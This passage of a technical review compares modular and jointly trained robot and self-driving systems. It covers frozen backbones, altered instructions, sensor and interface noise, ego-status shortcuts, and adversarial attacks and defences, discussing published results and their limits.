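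Freezing lowered the π models' scores by 23 to 56 points, but lowered those of the three newer GR00T models by at most six. With only 100 demonstrations of the long tasks, π0.5 fell from 86.8% to 21.2%. Chand and Villa Floran suggest that the π modules had co-adapted, so learning a new task required changes to both. GR00T's action module, by contrast, had already learned to work with fixed features. This could explain why freezing worked for GR00T but failed completely for Driess and colleagues, who had to train a new action module on features that no robot had used.

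The two families differ in other ways, and Chand and Villa Floran call their evidence correlational. With the backbone frozen, the newer GR00T models still had between 1.07 and 1.62 billion trainable weights, compared with 0.58 billion for π0 and 0.69 billion for π0.5. A larger action module may compensate better for features that don't quite suit the task. The training history of π0.5 also doesn't fit the explanation well. According to Driess and colleagues, its backbone first learned from action tokens alone, and the action module was added only in a later phase. Yet freezing the backbone reduced π0.5's performance nearly as much as π0's.

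Freezing the backbone also doesn't test whether the action module could work with a different one, because the action module keeps the backbone it has always worked with and only the task changes. A drop in success therefore shows that the new task required different features. None of these robot studies reports attaching a trained action module to a different backbone.

Such a swap can fail without any co-adaptation, so its result would need careful interpretation. Suppose one backbone represents a cup 3 centimetres to the right and 5 centimetres ahead as (3, 5), while another puts the distance ahead first and represents it as (5, 3). The two are equally accurate, but an action module trained with the first would reach for the wrong place with the second. The same would happen after insulated training, which keeps the backbone from adjusting to the action module, because the action module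 is still trained on one particular backbone's representations.

A fair way to test whether coupling causes co-adaptation would be to train several coupled and several insulated models from different random starts, exchange their backbones, and count how many demonstrations each action module needs to recover. If it does, the coupled models should need more demonstrations. Engineers who want to replace a backbone without retraining need an interface with a fixed meaning, such as the named concepts that Koh and colleagues used.

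### Wrong words in the instruction

A backbone that has kept its knowledge of language can still receive a wrong instruction, for example because a speech recogniser misheard the user. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied how π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 respond to altered instructions. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming an object that was not in the scene, and deleting the instruction.

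The researchers used activation patching to see where the words influenced the movement. They ran the model on the altered instruction, replaced the activations at one point in the action module with those from the original instruction, and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed. A large change means information relevant to the movement passes through that point. Both models responded strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but only weakly to rewording and absent objects.

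A strong response to a changed word may be correct. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly moves right when "left" becomes "right" also gets a larger error. The weak response to absent objects is ambiguous too. If the recogniser writes "violin" instead of "soup", it helps that the robot still reaches for the soup. But if someone really asks for a violin, the robot should stop or ask instead of moving the soup.

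The results for π0.5 are less certain than those for GR00T. Wulff and Cangelosi used a faster approximation for most measurements and checked some of them with exact patching. The correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods' results pointed in opposite directions. The experiment also used only recorded data, so it doesn't show how often a wrong word would make a robot fail. LIBERO has few scenes, and a model may be able to guess the task from the picture.

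Wulff and Cangelosi did not compare coupled with insulated training, so their results can't show which makes a robot more sensitive to wrong words. Protection against forgetting could increase that sensitivity. Suppose a robot has to choose between two objects, and one instruction in ten names the wrong one. A robot that has forgotten what the words mean picks the intended object half the time, whether or not the instruction is correct. A robot that obeys 90% of instructions picks the intended object 90% of the time when every instruction is correct, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time when one in ten is wrong. The errors lower its accuracy by eight percentage points, but it still picks the intended object far more often than the robot that forgot.

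For camera images, preserving the backbone's knowledge may instead reduce the number of upstream errors. A backbone that still recognises many kinds of household object should describe an unfamiliar kitchen more accurately. In a test with objects absent from the robot data, Driess and colleagues found that training on web data was especially important for following instructions. But a more accurate backbone doesn't make the action module better at handling the errors that remain. Coupled and insulated action modules both train on the backbone's real features, so both can learn to tolerate its ordinary errors. To find out which tolerates unfamiliar errors better, researchers would have to corrupt the images or features in the same way for both and measure how often each robot completes its task.

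## Sensor faults, attacks and other errors absent from training

Corrupting a robot's images tests something different from corrupting its features. Sensor noise δ changes the camera image x, so engineers can apply the same snowfall or dirty lens to any system with a camera. Interface noise ε changes the upstream module's description z. If z lists explicit objects, the noise has a clear meaning, such as a car that appears half a metre too far left. Learned features have no units, so noise in them can't be expressed as a distance in this way.

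For small errors, the action changes by roughly

sensor noise: J_g × J_f × δ

interface noise: J_g × ε

Here J_f measures how strongly the description responds to the image, and J_g measures how strongly the action responds to the description. Suppose J_f is 2 and J_g is 0.5 in system A, while J_f is 0.5 and J_g is 2 in system B. Both react equally to sensor noise, but B reacts four times as strongly to interface noise of the same size. Yet B may be A with every feature divided by four and the planner's weights for those features multiplied by four. That rescaling doesn't change how the car drives, but it changes the result of the interface test.

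When perception passes explicit objects to the planner, adding noise at that interface is a meaningful test, but only of the planner. Suppose a planner tolerates position errors of up to a metre. If fog makes one detector misplace cars by 0.3 metres and another by 2 metres, the planner works in fog with the first detector and fails with the second. A planner's score under interface noise therefore can't be compared with a whole system's score under sensor noise.

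### Plans that hardly depend on the cameras

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested VAD, a jointly trained driving system, with corrupted camera images and, in one version, blank ones. Perception became much worse, but the planned path changed little. Altering the car's speed reading changed the path a great deal.

Ego status is the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration. In recorded driving, it often predicts the next few seconds well, because most cars continue roughly as before. If the human driver has already started to brake, the planner can predict further braking from the deceleration, whether or not it has detected the reason. A planner can therefore learn to imitate the recordings while making little use of its cameras. AD-MLP, which planned from the car's motion alone, showed that this shortcut can work well on straight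 roads.

A useful test of robustness needs scenes in which the right action depends on the corrupted input, because otherwise a planner can score well by ignoring that input. Suppose the right action is to continue as before in 95 of 100 recorded scenes, and to react to an obstacle in the other five. A planner that ignores its cameras is right in 95 scenes, whether the lenses are clean or covered. A planner that uses them might be right in 99 scenes with clean lenses and 70 with covered ones. The first planner looks more robust because covering the lenses doesn't lower its score, and it gets more scenes right than the second when they are covered. But it fails in all five scenes with an obstacle, even with clean lenses. The same caution applies to the joint forecasters that lost little without a map they had hardly used.

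In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) blame the shortcut on mixing the car's speed into the camera features at an early stage. In their alternative, AdaptiveAD, one branch builds its view of the surroundings without the speed, another uses the speed, and a final module combines the two branches' plans. They tested AdaptiveAD and VAD with wrong speed readings, on nuScenes recordings and in simulated driving. The driving score rewards completed distance and penalises collisions and traffic violations.

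| Speed reading | VAD, path error | AdaptiveAD, path error | VAD, driving score | AdaptiveAD, driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| 100 metres per second | 14.93 m | 5.06 m | 6.1 | 9.4 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that AdaptiveAD depends much less on ego status. It did better than VAD in every comparison, but it was also better with the correct speed. On the recordings, a speed reading of zero increased VAD's path error 9.1-fold and AdaptiveAD's by a similar 8.7-fold. At 1.5 times the true speed, AdaptiveAD's error grew slightly more in proportion. The proportional increases differed clearly only at an implausible reading of 100 metres per second (360 km/h). The simulated results support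 the claim somewhat better. At 1.5 times the true speed, VAD lost 49% of its driving score and AdaptiveAD lost 40%.

VAD and AdaptiveAD both use joint training, so these results don't show whether the decision gradient encourages the shortcut. A separately trained planner can also learn the shortcut if it receives the car's speed. With joint training, the camera module, like the backup radar detector described earlier, may also learn little once the speed predicts the recorded path well. A separate upstream loss would solve that problem but wouldn't make the planner use the module's output.

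### Replayed recordings and simulated driving

Halving the speed reading multiplied VAD's path error by five but lowered its driving score by only 7%. The path errors come from open-loop tests, in which researchers replay a recorded drive and compare the system's planned path with the human driver's. The next image comes from the recording regardless of the plan. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the plan and generates the next image from its new position.

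At 10 metres per second, a plan to drive at half the true speed ends 15 metres short after three seconds. This is a large path error, although driving slowly may be harmless. Steering one degree off course displaces the car by only 17 centimetres after a second, but in closed-loop driving that displacement remains, and if the planner doesn't correct it, the car can drift into positions absent from the training data. A replay doesn't show this drift because each new image comes from the human driver's path.

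*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* reports large differences in closed-loop driving between planners with almost the same path error. Like PARA-Drive's, its planner takes a bird's-eye grid of features as input. The researchers hid the outer left and right parts of the grid, then merged neighbouring cells into larger patches. They tested each version on 220 short simulated routes.

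| Grid positions available to the planner | Routes completed successfully | Path error in replay |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

Reducing the grid to 375 positions raised success by 21 points but cut path error by only two centimetres. Further merging worsened both scores, presumably because it removed details the planner needed.

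With the full grid, the planner paid attention to distant places that were often hidden from view or irrelevant. The researchers suspect that it had memorised landmarks that happened to accompany certain manoeuvres in the training data, a problem they call causal confusion. Hiding the outer cells from the trained planner, without retraining it, raised its success rate from 36.4% to 41.4%, which supports this explanation.

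In these experiments, the researchers froze the network that produces the grid while the planner learned. The planning loss therefore did not train the upstream network, so gradient coupling can't have caused the problem or the improvement. Narrowing the interface improved driving by itself, even though the planner received less information.

### Snow on the lens and errors in a car park

Tests of natural faults rarely include a modular system. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the jointly trained UniAD on images with artificial snow, frost, spatter, low contrast and two kinds of sensor noise. They report that further training against deliberate attacks also reduced path error under these faults, by an average of 0.15 metres. They measured this on recordings, so the result may partly reflect how little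 the plans depend on the images.

*End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests both designs on the same task in a simulated car park with 64 spaces. In the modular system, a learned camera module maps the obstacles, the Hybrid A* search algorithm plans a path, and a separate controller follows it. The end-to-end policy turns camera images, the car's motion and the target position into steering, throttle and brake commands. An attempt succeeds if the car stops within 0.6 metres of the target sideways, 1 metre lengthwise and 10 degrees in direction.

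Random errors were added to the speed reading and the target position. The table shows the change in each system's success rate relative to its rate without these errors.

| Added error | Modular system | End-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (success rate) | 59.1% | 87.5% |
| Speed, 10% | −0.8% | −0.2% |
| Speed, 30% | −4.9% | −3.5% |
| Target position, 0.2 m | −0.3% | +0.2% |
| Target position, 0.5 m | −1.3% | 0.0% |

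Chen and colleagues conclude that end-to-end methods are generally more resilient to both kinds of noise. For speed noise, this depends on whether the loss in success rate is measured in relative terms or in percentage points. A relative loss of 4.9% from a rate of 59.1% is 2.9 percentage points, while a relative loss of 3.5% from 87.5% is 3.1 points. The success rates without noise also have standard deviations of almost four points, so none of these differences is convincing.

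Chen and colleagues had varied the target position while training the end-to-end policy, so it had already encountered target errors. They name this as the likely reason for its resilience. Hybrid A* doesn't learn, so it could not be prepared in this way. The comparison is therefore further evidence for training on noisy inputs, but it provides little evidence about the decision gradient.

The noise may also have been easier to handle than a lasting fault, such as a badly mounted camera, whose errors would not cancel out. If the target were off by a fixed amount throughout each attempt, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres sideways, a car that parked exactly on it would miss the 0.6-metre tolerance in 23% of attempts. The modular system lost far less than that, so the errors probably varied during each attempt and partly cancelled out.

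The end-to-end policy clearly succeeded more often, but the modular system was a weak baseline. It ran out of time in 21.1% of attempts, and Chen and colleagues say that tuning its search and how often it replans could improve it substantially. The ranking also depends on the choice of end-to-end policy. When Chen and colleagues trained an earlier one, E2EParking, on 820 demonstrations, it parked successfully in only 17.6% of attempts, compared with 74.7% for its original version, which was trained on much more data. They did not test moving obstacles, weather or changes in lighting.

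### Realistic detector errors that cause collisions

Random noise may miss the rare combinations of errors that cause accidents. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a generator to imitate a particular object detector and searched its outputs for errors that make a planner fail.

The generator receives a map and the true positions of all objects, and learns to produce the flawed list of objects that the detector would report. Because the detector may fail in several ways in the same scene, each object has a code of 32 random numbers that determines the error. The generator learns how likely different codes are in each scene by predicting a mean and standard deviation for each number. It also has 128 spare slots for phantom objects. Because it processes the whole scene, it can reproduce linked errors, such as two detections of one car at different distances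 or a row of parked cars that all point the wrong way.

Hanselmann and colleagues tested how realistic their error model was. For three camera-based detectors, it matched the detector's precision at different confidence levels 15% to 32% more closely than the best simpler error model. A planner also had about the same collision rate when given typical generated errors as when given the detector's real ones.

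To find harmful errors, they searched for codes that brought the planned path close to another object, but kept every number z within a limit:

μ − κσ ≤ z ≤ μ + κσ

A larger κ permits more unusual errors. The table shows how often the planned path led to a collision within three seconds.

| Detector | Real detections | Typical generated errors | Harmful errors, κ = 1 | Harmful errors, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
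| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

The largest relative increase in collisions was with BEVFormer, at 85% over typical generated errors, or 2.8 more per 100 scenes. The harmful errors often made the car brake suddenly or accelerate in standing traffic.

Hanselmann and colleagues had trained a separate planner on each detector's real outputs, including its ordinary errors, but this weakness remained. With DETR3D, the errors that caused collisions were about as large as the detector's real errors on the same recordings, or smaller, so the detector's average error would not reveal them.

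The collision rates do not predict how often accidents would happen, however, because Hanselmann and colleagues searched for the worst case instead of drawing errors at random. They penalised improbable codes, but an object list can look ordinary even though its combination of errors almost never occurs. They also used recordings and a fairly simple planner, so the car could not correct a bad plan when the next detections arrived.

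No equivalent figure exists for a jointly trained system, but that is not evidence that joint systems are safer. The generator imitates lists of objects, and Hanselmann and colleagues leave an extension to learned features for future work. Engineers can therefore use this method to find weaknesses in a planner with an explicit interface, but not yet in one that reads learned features.

### Deliberate attacks

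An attacker can do far more harm than random noise of the same size. Suppose a steering command depends equally on 10,000 pixel values, and each may change by at most ε. If w is the effect of one pixel per unit of change, random changes mostly cancel, while coordinated ones add up:

random: about √10,000 × w × ε = 100 wε

coordinated: 10,000 × w × ε = 10,000 wε

The coordinated change is 100 times larger, although both might look the same to a person.

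Dinashi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, tested attacks on a modular system in which one network marks the lane in the camera image and another computes the steering angle from the marked lane and the image. Attacks on the steering network quickly made the simulated car fail, while random noise of equal size had a negligible effect on its steering. Attacks on the lane detector needed much larger changes to do comparable harm. Because the steering network sees the camera image directly, even a perfect lane detector could not have protected it. Training the steering network on attacked inputs made the car noticeably safer.

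Zhang and colleagues applied a similar defence to joint systems by training UniAD and VAD further with harmful noise in the images and in the features that pass between modules. The table shows path errors on nuScenes recordings with clean images and under the strongest of their standard attacks on each original system.

| System | Clean, before defence | Clean, after defence | Attacked, before defence | Attacked, after defence |
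|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 1.28 m | 2.55 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD | 0.73 m | 1.08 m | 1.35 m | 1.24 m |

After the defence, UniAD was somewhat less accurate on clean images but considerably more accurate under attack. VAD's results show why total error under attack and the error added by the attack need to be reported separately. The added error fell from 0.62 to 0.16 metres, but total error under attack fell by only 0.11 metres because error on clean images rose by almost half. It is also hard to explain why, after the defence, VAD's plans were more accurate under several attacks than on clean images.

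When Zhang and colleagues froze UniAD's tracking module during this training, robustness hardly changed or even improved, whereas freezing the planner greatly reduced it. This agrees with Dinashi's finding that hardening the downstream module, which doesn't require a gradient across the interface, can be effective. However, UniAD's other upstream modules could still adapt, so the test does not rule out a benefit from the gradient.

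Zhang and colleagues also attacked the features inside UniAD and VAD, with the same numerical limit on the noise. When the attack targeted the plan, UniAD's path error rose to 5.97 metres and VAD's to 1.95 metres. They suggest that VAD's design may be more resilient. But if VAD's features typically have larger values than UniAD's, the same limit allows a smaller relative change, as in the rescaling example.

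In simulated driving, VAD was more vulnerable than UniAD. Noise prepared without access to the target system lowered VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6 and UniAD's only from 39.4 to 37.9. The order was reversed on recordings, where noise transferred from another model of the same design raised UniAD's path error from 1.08 to 1.93 metres and VAD's only from 0.73 to 0.79. The attacks were not identical, but the reversal suggests that recordings alone are not enough to judge robustness. The defence's benefit for VAD in simulation is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues give its score under attack as 35.4 in one place and 26.9 in another.

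Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, attacked only the cameras of two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser. Blurring every image lowered Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74.2 to 1.5. Blurring one image in eleven, or about two per second, lowered Transfuser's score to 36 and Interfuser's to 70. Blur also occurs without an attacker, so these results matter for ordinary camera faults.

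Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's generally smaller drops in score to a safety controller that restricts its actions. These restrictions also made it stop unnecessarily and run out of time without any attack, which is why its normal score was only 74.2. Only the largest effects can be trusted, because all the results come from one 1.1-kilometre route, where a single collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6. For example, Transfuser still scored 100 with strong electrical interference in every fourth image, but only 21.6 with the same interference in every eleventh image.

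These attack studies don't allow a fair comparison of the two designs, because Dinashi tested a modular system, Zhang and Sahu and their colleagues tested only end-to-end ones, and the tasks, attacks and scores differed. A fair test would train the same detector and planner with and without a stop-gradient, then attack both versions in closed-loop driving, giving the attacker the same knowledge and the same limit on image changes each time.

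A separate warning system could protect either design. Sahu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise attacks from inconsistencies between cameras and between successive images. It correctly classified all 4,450 test examples, including the clean ones, but the test used the same three kinds of attack as the training. Methods that only looked for unusual images recognised the blur but could not reliably distinguish the subtler attacks from clean images, so a warning system may also miss kinds of fault absent from its training.
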